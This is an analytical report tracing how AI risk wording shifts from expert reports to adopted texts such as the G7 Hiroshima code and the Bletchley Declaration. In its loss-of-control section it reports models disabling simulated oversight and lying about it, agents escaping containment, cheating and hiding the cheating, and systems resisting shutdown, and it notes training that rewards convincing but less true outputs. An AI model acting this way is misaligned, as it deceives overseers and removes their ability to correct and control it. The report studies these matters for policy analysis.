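# How AI Risk Wording Changes Between Expert Drafts and Adopted International Declarations

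## What these declarations are and which expert warnings they draw on

A non-binding declaration is a text in which governments state shared views or intentions without taking on legal obligations. Since 2023, governments have adopted several on artificial intelligence in the G7 group of large advanced economies, at AI summits and at the United Nations. Scientists and advisers give negotiators reports on what AI might do, but only some of the reports' vocabulary reaches the final texts. This report follows three of those terms from text to text: loss of control, catastrophic risk and market concentration.

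A declaration differs from a treaty in that governments do not intend it to be legally binding. Under the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a document that governments intend to carry only political or moral weight is not an international agreement. The standard example is the Final Act of the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security. Ignoring a declaration does not breach international law, as breaking a treaty does, though it may damage a state's reputation. Non-binding instruments can carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Congress takes them seriously enough that in 2022 it began requiring the Secretary of State to submit the text of some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*.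 Negotiators can also disagree over whether to state a document's legal status. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a classic article, recounts that at Helsinki the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to a sentence stating outright that the Final Act was not a treaty.

These declarations have no legal force, so much of their meaning depends on their verbs. A government that "commits" to testing AI models promises to do it, while one that "recognises" a risk only accepts that the risk exists. "Note" is weaker still, since in UN usage it implies neither approval nor disapproval. Drafters also avoid treaty verbs such as "shall" and "undertake" and use "should" or "intend to" instead. Negotiators can therefore keep a phrase like "loss of control" but remove most of the sentence's content by changing "commit to prevent" to "note".

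The host government usually writes the first draft of a summit declaration. In the G7, the country that holds the yearly presidency normally writes it, and at the UN, the diplomats chairing the negotiation write and circulate what they call a zero draft. Other governments then ask for changes. Governments do not vote on a summit declaration, and one that dislikes the final text can decline to endorse it.

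The series began in 2023 with the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7, under Japan's leadership, produced principles and a code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participating governments issued the Bletchley Declaration. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has a chapter on AI. France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

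### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim version, ready for the Seoul summit. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, appeared shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out the same month as the New Delhi summit. All three cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and none recommends policies.

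Governments comment on the report but do not control it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the interim version and the first full edition. The chair appoints the writers. Each country that attended Bletchley nominates a member of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and gives feedback on drafts. The chair decides when the panel cannot agree, and has authority over the final wording. A panel member who still objects can have the objection printed. For the second edition, the panel again gave "technical feedback only", and the writers acted on comments where they thought it appropriate.

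The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for these principles. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves any line of Bengio's report. The report is therefore a usable baseline, because its phrases reflect what the writers thought the evidence supported rather than what thirty delegations would accept.

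The separation is not complete, though. Many panel members are officials. In July 2025 the membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page included France's national coordinator for AI and a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. The second edition lists 29 nominating countries, which do not include the United States. The UK also supplies the secretariat and has agreed to continue until the report has a long-term international home, according to the UK government (2025). Companies had no input into the interim version, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each reviewed both later editions.

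Only one of the more than thirty panel members recorded a dissent in the interim version. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. The rest of the panel may have been content, or the writers may have already addressed most objections in earlier drafts. The printed record does not show which.

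### What the experts mean by loss of control

In the first full edition, Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". They repeat that phrase in the second edition's summary, but in its chapter on the subject they write that regaining control "is either extremely costly or impossible". The two versions are close but not equivalent. For example, if everyone knew that a system could be stopped by shutting down a national power grid, the path to regaining control would be clear but ruinous. The newer wording plainly covers that case, while the older wording arguably does not.

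Other definitions are easier to meet. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model with an unreliable off-switch could meet this definition, even if engineers had safely isolated it. If a declaration mentions loss of control without defining it, readers can choose either meaning, which may be part of why negotiators like the phrase.

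The 2025 edition also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people hand decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to supervise, or they trust the systems and stop checking. The 2025 edition concentrates on the active kind, and the 2026 edition moves part of the passive kind to a chapter on human autonomy. The distinction matters when reading declarations because a sentence about "human oversight" may address only the passive kind.

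Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the description of their disagreement has changed between editions. In the interim version, some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and some see it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. In the first full edition, the last group sees a "modest-likelihood" risk instead. The 2026 edition describes two groups, one that finds the scenarios implausible and one that finds them likely enough to merit attention.

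The case for concern starts with misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Training rewards whatever human raters approve of, and raters make mistakes. In one study, a model that received hurried human feedback learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true. In some mathematical models, a capable system with almost any goal has reason to avoid interference, since an overseer might stop it from reaching that goal. The 2025 edition acknowledges that some key mathematical models falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. Sceptics reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

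All three versions found that existing systems could not cause loss of control. The latest version relies on evidence published before December 2025. By then, models in laboratory tests had already disabled simulated oversight when told to reach a goal "at all costs", and had then made false statements about doing so. Events since then have made the finding less reassuring. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents from leading companies that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. The second edition lists evading oversight among the capabilities required for loss of control.

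### Catastrophic risk and market concentration

Catastrophic risk is harder to define because the report sorts risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and does not treat catastrophic risk as a category. Very large harms are the extreme cases in several of these groups. The interim version's glossary defines a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and has no entry for catastrophic risk.

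Catastrophe is also different from loss of control. Both the interim version and the first full edition give the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Bengio and the other writers also name malicious use and market concentration as routes to catastrophe that involve no loss of control. In July 2026 Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, likewise separated catastrophic harm that AI causes "on its own" from harm due to malicious users, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. So governments can delete "loss of control" from a text and keep a warning about catastrophe, or do the reverse.

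The experts' language about the worst outcomes grew stronger over time. The interim version describes hypothetical scenarios of "catastrophic harm to humans". Both later editions report that some experts give credence to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity".

The interim version and the first full edition each have a chapter on market concentration and single points of failure. The 2025 definition of market concentration is the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry, which reduces competition and gives them more control over prices and innovation. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole system. According to the chapter, building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most firms out. Companies already in the market spread that cost over many customers and use their data to improve the next model,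 so their lead grows. Hospitals, banks and government agencies then end up relying on the same few models, and a single flaw can affect all of them at once. The interim version gives the example of several banks that use the same model, make the same choices and together destabilise the market.

This argument has stronger evidence for concentration, which is easy to document, than for a cascade of failures. According to the 2025 edition, three companies control 67% of cloud computing services. The cascade is mostly conjecture, and there is no established method for modelling it, according to the same chapter.

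The second edition drops the chapter on market concentration. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The systemic risks it covers are now those to labour markets and human autonomy. "Concentration of power" still appears in a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose government was about to host the next summit. The negotiators in New Delhi therefore had a current expert text with a long chapter on loss of control but none on market concentration.

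### Three comparisons and five outcomes

Wording can change at three points, and each needs its own comparison. Comparing an expert text with a draft shows which warnings the drafting government chose to include. Comparing the draft with the adopted text shows what changed in negotiation. Comparing an adopted text with its successor shows how the series changes over time, although the cause of any change is harder to isolate because the host, the participants and the political climate all change at once.

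In each comparison a term can meet one of five fates. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | What happens to the term | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | It keeps its wording and its force | "We recognise the risk of loss of control." | "We recognise the risk of loss of control." |
| Softened | It stays, with a weaker verb or an added hedge | "We commit to preventing loss of control." | "We note concerns about loss of control." |
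| Replaced | A different term takes its place | "AI poses catastrophic risks." | "AI poses significant challenges." |
| Dropped | It goes, and nothing takes its place | "AI raises risks of fraud and market concentration." | "AI raises risks of fraud." |
| Added | It appears for the first time | "AI raises risks of fraud." | "AI raises risks of fraud and market concentration." |

Replacements are often milder than the original terms, so this report uses the noun to distinguish softening from replacement. A term counts as softened if the original noun remains and as replaced if the noun has changed, whether the new noun is milder or harsher.

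### Limits of the evidence

The comparison between draft and adopted text is the most informative of the three and the worst documented. The UN publishes some versions, but elsewhere the public sees most drafts only when someone leaks them. A leaked draft is one version among several, so a term removed in the second version and restored in the fourth appears never to have changed. Leaks are also a skewed sample, because people tend to leak a text when they want to stop something in it.

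Most records of the negotiations are not public. Comparing two versions of a text can show that a word changed, but rarely who asked for the change or why. A government may have objected to the word, the host may have cut it in advance to avoid an objection, or an editor may have wanted a shorter paragraph.

The links between expert texts and declarations are even looser. The interim version of Bengio's report did not exist when governments adopted the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts. The nearest expert source for Bletchley is a paper on frontier AI that the UK government published in 2023, and the nearest for the Global Digital Compact is the work of the UN's advisory body on AI. The first full edition of Bengio's report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, too late to shape a first draft, but this doesn't rule out its influence, because panel members, many of them officials,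 had received a near-final version earlier. Even identical wording is weak evidence that a declaration borrowed from an expert text, since Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were worrying about machines escaping human control decades before any government put the idea in a declaration.

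## The G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023

On 30 October 2023 the G7 issued a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI companies. Neither text contains the phrases "loss of control", "catastrophic risk" or "market concentration". But in the code, governments asked companies to test for models that copy themselves, which is one way people might lose control of them. The wording came from the White House, which had published an almost identical phrase in July in a set of promises by AI companies.

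### From the leaders' mandate to the October draft

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes their list of possible topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The leaders did not mention weapons, accidents or control.

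In June Japan sent the members a questionnaire and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023) reports that every respondent named disinformation as a risk, and most named threats to intellectual property and privacy. When Canada's privacy commissioner later described the results to parliamentarians, he put disinformation first, followed by copyright, privacy and bias (testimony on openparliament.ca).

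The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents these answers alongside a short history of the technology. It was the closest the process came to an expert text, but governments supplied its ranking of risks. They had therefore chosen which risks to stress before anyone drafted a principle. The OECD's website describes risks in broader terms, and its page *Risks and Unknowns* covers power-seeking AI, the collective disempowerment of people and the concentration of AI resources. A survey of researchers might have given the negotiators a different starting list.

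The G7's *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* of 7 September 2023 summarised the OECD's findings and listed "security and safety" last among the named areas of concern. The ministers called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and outlined ten principles for it. By October they had added an eleventh, on training data, and agreed a draft for consultation. The European Commission opened its survey on 13 October, according to its page *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*.

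The leaders adopted the final texts 17 days later. Japan's own consultation closed on 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so anyone who replied in its last six days was commenting on a draft that had already been replaced. Those replies could still have informed a later revision, because the G7 (2023) leaders promised to review and update both documents.

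### What changed between the draft and the adopted texts

The table compares the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) with the two texts the G7 adopted, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It covers the passages closest to loss of control and catastrophic risk, and leaves out items on matters such as watermarking, cybersecurity and technical standards.

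| Passage | October draft | Adopted principles | Adopted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble: what to avoid | Systems that "violate human rights", among others | Phrase dropped | Phrase dropped |
| Item 1: testing | No specific dangers | No specific dangers | Seven risks added |
| Item 4: sharing information | "Dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities" | Retained | Retained |
| Item 11: training data | Safeguards on data that could cause "harmful model capabilities" | Dropped | Dropped |

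The change to item 11 matters most for catastrophic risk. A model that has never seen detailed papers on engineering viruses is probably less useful to someone who wants to make one, so filtering training data is a way to prevent misuse before a model exists. The draft covered this, if vaguely. In the adopted texts, the item covers bias, privacy and intellectual property, and its heading no longer includes the word "audits". The code did add weapons, but under testing, where a company looks for dangerous abilities after the model has acquired them.

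The preamble also became weaker. The draft said companies should not build certain kinds of system, while the adopted texts say they should not build or deploy systems "in ways" that do certain kinds of harm. This change makes it harder to argue that a product is unacceptable in itself. Both adopted texts still rule out "substantial risks" to human rights.

Under item 4, companies should share information on attempts by "AI actors" to circumvent safeguards. In their September statement, the ministers use "AI actors" to mean the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, though the phrase is easy to misread as meaning AI systems themselves. The closest the principles come to loss of control is the reference to unintended capabilities in the same item.

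The consultation covered only the principles. The seven risks in the code therefore count as additions to the October draft, but an earlier version of the code may already have contained them.

### The list of risks and its American source

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023. The first commits the companies to red-teaming their models, or attacking them as an adversary would, and to giving "significant attention" to five kinds of risk. All five reappear in the G7 code in the same order.

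| White House commitments, July | G7 code, October |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Adds nuclear weapons and mentions non-state actors |
| Cyber capabilities | "Offensive cyber capabilities" |
| Tool use, including control of physical systems | Adds health, safety and critical infrastructure |
| Capacity to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "Making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
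| Societal risks, such as bias | Adds violations of privacy and other laws |
| No equivalent | Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation |
| No equivalent | A "chain reaction" that could affect up to "an entire city" |

Other passages point to copying. Both texts recommend "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. Most of the code sets out what organisations "should" do, but after the list of risks it refers to "organizations making these commitments". That phrase suits the American document, in which companies were making commitments, but not one written by governments. The borrowing had begun before October, since each of the eight White House commitments has a recognisable counterpart among the ten principles that ministers sketched in September.

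The White House had also announced in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", so it is safe to conclude that the item on self-copying came from the United States. It is less clear whether G7 negotiators worked from the published commitments or American officials were drafting both texts at once. The two documents also don't show whether a company or an official first suggested the phrase.

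The G7 copied the White House list with changes. Under the G7 code, companies had to devote attention to the risks only "as appropriate", which is softer than the American wording. But the code covers more risks, including disinformation, which was missing from the White House text and was the members' top concern in the OECD questionnaire. The result combines American concerns about what models can do with the other members' concerns about how people use them, though the Americans had also answered the questionnaire.

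Self-copying is also narrower than loss of control, which is a situation rather than an ability. A model that has spread to other computers is harder to switch off, because shutting down the original leaves the copies running. But an engineer could tell a model to copy itself, or to train a smaller model, and remain in charge throughout. A company can test in a laboratory whether a model can copy itself, which may be why the phrase suited a code about testing.

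The code comes closest to describing catastrophic risk in general in its "chain reaction" item, which resembles the cascade of failures in Bengio's reports. The G7 describes harm to a city, a community or "an entire domain activity", presumably a sector such as banking. Such harm would be severe, but far short of the extinction scenarios that some experts take seriously.

### Why the code could name specific dangers

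Part of the explanation must be that seven like-minded governments and the EU can agree on more than a large conference can. The Bletchley Declaration, two days later, needed the agreement of 28 countries, including China. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same small group wrote the principles, which name no specific dangers.

The two texts differ in their audience. The principles apply to everyone from developers to users, and a hospital that uses a chatbot cannot sensibly test whether it self-replicates. The code is for organisations building the most advanced systems, which can. An instruction to test also needs an object. "Test for catastrophic risk" would leave an engineer wondering where to start, while "test whether the model can copy itself" describes an experiment. (The code is also a longer and more detailed document, so some of the difference may just be a matter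 of length.)

Asking companies to look for a risk commits governments to less than "recognising" it would, since no government has to believe that a model will ever copy itself. The code is also voluntary, and jurisdictions may apply it in their own ways. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that it aligns closely with policies G7 members already had, so it asked little that was new of governments.

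The companies most affected had little reason to object, since several had accepted most of the list in July. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, report that Anthropic endorsed the code in November 2023 "alongside the White House Commitments". They also consider the code unusual among AI principles in specifying who should do what.

### Market concentration

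Market concentration is missing from the leaders' list of topics, the ministers' September summary, the October draft and both adopted texts, where the word "market" appears only in the phrase "placement on the market". Because the term was never introduced, none of the five outcomes applies. The White House commitments do not mention market concentration either, which is unsurprising because they depended on the agreement of the largest AI companies.

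The G7 did discuss market concentration elsewhere. In a 2024 communiqué on AI, its competition authorities warned that high costs, economies of scale and accumulated data could make it hard for new firms to enter the market and could reward those that moved first, according to the National Law Review's summary. Bengio makes much the same argument in his chapter on concentration. The G7 High-Level Panel of Experts also included a section in its report on AI on the question "competition or market concentration?"

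The G7 governments considered concentration a problem, but they had given AI safety to digital ministers and competition to competition authorities, and each group wrote about its own subject. This seems a better explanation than a dispute over the wording, since there is no sign of one in the published texts. Someone who reads only the Hiroshima documents would not learn that the G7 was concerned about concentration.

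### What became of the wording

The code had no monitoring system when the leaders adopted it, only a promise to develop one. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The resulting reporting framework is a questionnaire that companies complete voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced the framework on 7 February 2025 in *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct*. The first reports appeared that April, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

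The framework has seven sections. In the first, organisations explain how they define, identify and evaluate risks, and a later one covers research on safety and social risks. The original version used free-text answers, so a company could describe its testing in its own categories without working through the code's seven risks, which makes the reports hard to compare. The OECD's 2025 analysis found that larger developers tended to have more advanced assessments of systemic and society-wide risks, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). The named participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD announcement reproduced in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

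Participation grew slowly at first. Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025 and 25 were taking part by May 2026, according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. On 28 May 2026 the OECD moved its framework to a second version, which uses multiple-choice questions to attract a broader range of organisations, including smaller firms. By then 57 organisations had said they would use it. The new format should make answers easier to compare, but multiple-choice answers give less detail about how a company tests a model.

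The G7's *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), from the summit in Kananaskis, Canada, repeats none of the specific dangers listed in the code. It is mainly about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI, and it mentions the Hiroshima Process several times, chiefly as a way to build trust among businesses and consumers. It raises other problems, including pressure on energy grids, job security and the exclusion of developing countries. The G7 had the same members as in 2023, which is further evidence that a small, like-minded membership is not enough to produce specific warnings, although the US administration and the purpose of the text had also changed.

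G7 leaders returned to frontier AI at Evian, France, in June 2026. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they cited the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models. They also gave finance ministers and central bank governors the new task of working with regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. This request is about the economy rather than models that copy themselves, though a financial crisis that began with a faulty or misused model would fit the code's "chain reaction" item.

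The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders, a first for the G7 according to the G7 Research Group. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. It would matter only if a few American companies had models that other countries could not easily replace. The competition authorities had described a similar problem two years earlier.

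## The Bletchley Declaration, 2023

The G7's code asked companies to test for particular dangers, including models that copy themselves, but did not use the word "catastrophic". Two days later, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, a much larger group of governments warned of "catastrophic" harm in the Bletchley Declaration but did not mention self-copying models. The declaration is milder than the draft the UK had circulated in October. Negotiators removed the word "dangerous" and a clause about AI systems that seek influence.

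### The UK's discussion paper

The UK planned the summit around two risks. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists them as misuse and loss of control, and its *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme* includes a session devoted to loss of control.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published on 25 October, gives the fullest account of both. Eight reviewers commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises AI hype. The paper represents neither their views nor government policy.

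It covers what Bengio's later reports call passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions to AI systems, and active loss of control, in which the systems "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The first can make the second easier, since a system that people have already put in charge of something important is better placed to gain more influence.

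The active kind would require a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition could come from a bad actor, who might give a system the goal of preserving itself, or from training that leaves the system with unintended goals. The relevant abilities are manipulation, hacking, and surviving and spreading across computer networks. The paper reports early signs of some of these in the models of 2023, which could maintain a consistent lie in simple games of deception. It describes such abilities as not yet posing a significant risk.

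"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" hedged heavily on loss of control. It reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely and that some thought the subject a distraction from present harms, while many others feared it could be "permanent and catastrophic". It also said that AI systems would need some control over systems such as military or financial ones to cause a catastrophe.

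### The draft of 16 October and the adopted text

Governments had been discussing a draft declaration for more than a week when the paper appeared. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted from a version dated 16 October in a Bloomberg report, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The table compares their quotations with the adopted text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

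| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Adopted text, 1 November | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people design and use AI | It "must" be safe and human-centric | It "should" be safe and human-centric | Softened |
| Rank of misuse and control among frontier risks | "The most significant of these risks arise" from them | "Substantial risks may arise" from them | Softened |
| Control | "Issues of control", including the possibility that AI will "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Softened |
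| Scale of harm | "Significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Catastrophic" retained |
| Source of that harm | "The most dangerous capabilities" | "The most significant capabilities" | Softened |
| Narrow AI, built for one kind of task | "Dangerous capabilities" | "Capabilities that cause harm" | Softened |
| What developers should monitor | "Potentially dangerous capabilities" | "Potentially harmful capabilities" | Softened |
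| Metrics for evaluating models | "Clear" | "Appropriate" | Softened |

Milligan and Deutsch quoted only fragments of the draft, so passages in the adopted text that they did not quote, such as the one on bias and privacy, may also have been in the draft.

The passage on control changed the most. Ten words of the draft, from "seek" to "human control", also appear in the UK's discussion paper, so the wording of one probably came from the other. But the paper attributes the worry to "some experts" and adds that others contest it, while the draft's only hedge is "may". The UK was asking governments to endorse a disputed theory with less qualification than it had used in its own paper.

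The draft describes AI systems that seek influence, causing people to lose control. The adopted text doesn't describe AI systems as seeking anything. It refers only to "issues" that are "unintended" and relate to "alignment", meaning whether a system does what people want. A government that thinks it absurd to credit software with ambitions would have had trouble endorsing the draft, but it could easily accept the adopted wording, because few people dispute that software sometimes does things its makers did not intend.

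The change had some benefit, because the adopted wording covers more cases than the draft. Alignment is the researchers' own term, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from a Washington think tank, treats losing control over frontier AI as one scenario of misalignment among others. The adopted wording would therefore fit the discussion paper's example of medical algorithms that recommended the wrong prescriptions, even though no one suspects those algorithms of seeking influence. But unlike the draft, which described a situation that any government would want to prevent, the adopted text sets no threshold of seriousness for its "issues of control", so it would also fit a chatbot that replies in French to a question in English.

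The phrase "loss of control" appears neither in the adopted text nor in the parts of the draft that Milligan and Deutsch quoted. Judging from those quotations, the UK had already replaced "loss" with "issues" by 16 October, and later negotiation softened the remaining wording.

The adopted text removes all four uses of "dangerous" in the quotations, so the change was more likely deliberate than routine editing. Negotiators replaced three of them with "harmful" or "cause harm". This changes the tone more than the meaning, since a dangerous ability is roughly one that could cause harm.

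The switch from "most dangerous" to "most significant" capabilities matters more. Calling an ability dangerous is a judgement about it, while "significant" only means large or important. The ability to design new proteins, for instance, is significant to a medical researcher whether or not a terrorist could misuse it. There is a case for the new wording, because one of the summit's roundtables concluded that the properties that make AI beneficial also make it risky, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). If so, there may be no separate set of dangerous abilities to single out. But a regulator still has to choose which abilities to restrict, and "dangerous" at least gives a reason for the choice.

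The adopted text also drops the draft's ranking of risks. In the draft, misuse and problems of control were the sources of "the most significant" risks at the frontier. In the adopted text, "substantial" risks "may" arise from them, and other risks could be just as large. This suited governments that cared more about disinformation or bias.

"Must" became "should" in the opening paragraph. Neither verb is binding, but campaigners could have quoted "must" against any government that allowed unsafe AI. "Should" is easier to treat as an aspiration, and it was also the usual verb in the G7 code. The change from "clear" to "appropriate" metrics similarly gives governments more latitude, because each can decide what is appropriate.

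Negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" and barely changed the sentence around it. They replaced "significant" harm with "serious" harm, which is if anything a little stronger, though they may simply have wanted to avoid repeating "significant", which they had moved to the end of the same sentence. The harm can still be "either deliberate or unintentional", so governments accepted that a catastrophe might happen without anyone intending it. They did not define "catastrophic" or describe how such a catastrophe would come about. In the discussion paper, catastrophe might follow if AI systems gained influence at people's expense, but the declaration does not connect its warning about catastrophe to its warning about control, which comes three sentences earlier.

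One change went in the opposite direction. The draft assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to developers of unusually powerful and potentially dangerous capabilities. The adopted text assigned it to everyone developing frontier AI, "in particular" those with the most powerful systems.

### Market concentration

The discussion paper's section on the concentration of market power gives the same reasons for it as Bengio's later reports, chiefly high costs and the leader's access to user data. It adds that a leading company might use its own AI to speed up research. Consumers would then have less choice and less say over their personal data. The paper also lists surveillance and "an erosion of democratic norms" as possible consequences, which goes further than most competition authorities would.

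Neither the declaration nor the quoted parts of the draft mention the power of the companies that sell AI. The nearest passages, on the "digital divide" and the "development gap", concern poorer countries' access to AI. Wider access would not necessarily reduce the companies' power, since a government could close the digital divide entirely by buying from one American firm.

The agenda probably explains the omission. The paper presents concentration as a "risk factor" that might make other risks worse, and the UK had organised the summit around the risks themselves. None of the eight roundtables was about competition, though the scientists' roundtable warned in passing of "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet".

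### Who negotiated the text

The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, so the group was far more varied than the G7. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The changes in the table probably took nine days at most. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, according to Milligan and Deutsch, and they seem to have done so. *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023), an entry in the Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents, lists a "final version of the communiqué" with that date.

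Six EU member states attended the summit in their own right. The other 21 relied on the European Commission, which had little left to negotiate by the time they formally approved its negotiations. In the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), officials asked every member state to answer "YES or NO" by five o'clock on 30 October. A state could attach a statement, but the form had no place for amendments. Every delegation voted yes, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023).

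None of these documents identifies who objected to "dangerous" or to the clause about influence. The Commission is unlikely to have objected to the clause. It was pressing for an international process to collaborate on frontier AI safety, and it wanted the summit's approach to match the EU's own AI legislation. Milligan and Deutsch reported that this included a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and on "the ability for advanced systems to lose control". The adopted text allows countries to make their own "classifications and categorisations of risk", which suits the EU's AI Act because the act sorts AI systems by level of risk. The Commission may be responsible for that passage, though other governments with their own rules also had reason to want it.

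The UK government's press release on the day of the declaration still described frontier AI as the systems with "the most urgent and dangerous risks". This suggests that the UK did not object to the word "dangerous", and makes it more likely that another government asked for the change, although a press office and a negotiating team can easily differ over a word.

The available evidence does not suggest that China, the participant furthest from the UK politically, weakened the declaration's wording. The Chinese government endorsed a text that mentions catastrophic harm, and some of China's best-known computer scientists were asking for stronger language.

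### Scientists who wanted stronger wording

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023 by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its 24 authors included the prominent Chinese academics Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Declaration's phrase "issues of control" could include minor malfunctions, which the word "irreversible" rules out.

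Yao and Zhang also joined Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in convening a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, that month. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the meeting, according to its own account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The participants called for coordinated global action to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity", as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports. Here "uncontrolled" describes the development of AI rather than an AI system. Governments might have found this easier to accept than the UK's draft, since controlling what companies develop is ordinary regulation. But the statement is dated 31 October, six days after the apparent final version of the declaration, so it came too late for negotiators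 to use its wording.

Meyer (2023), citing the Financial Times, reports in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". Meyer cautions that this was not yet the official Chinese position. The academics' support for stronger wording is therefore weak evidence of what China's diplomats asked for.

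Their attendance may have had more effect in China than on the text. In a study of China's AI safety institute, which opened in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the attendance of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley among the events that led to the institute. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Yao and Xue among the institute's leaders, along with Yi Zeng, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against superhuman AI, also quotes the declaration as evidence of China's position, nearly three years after it was adopted and although it has no legal force.

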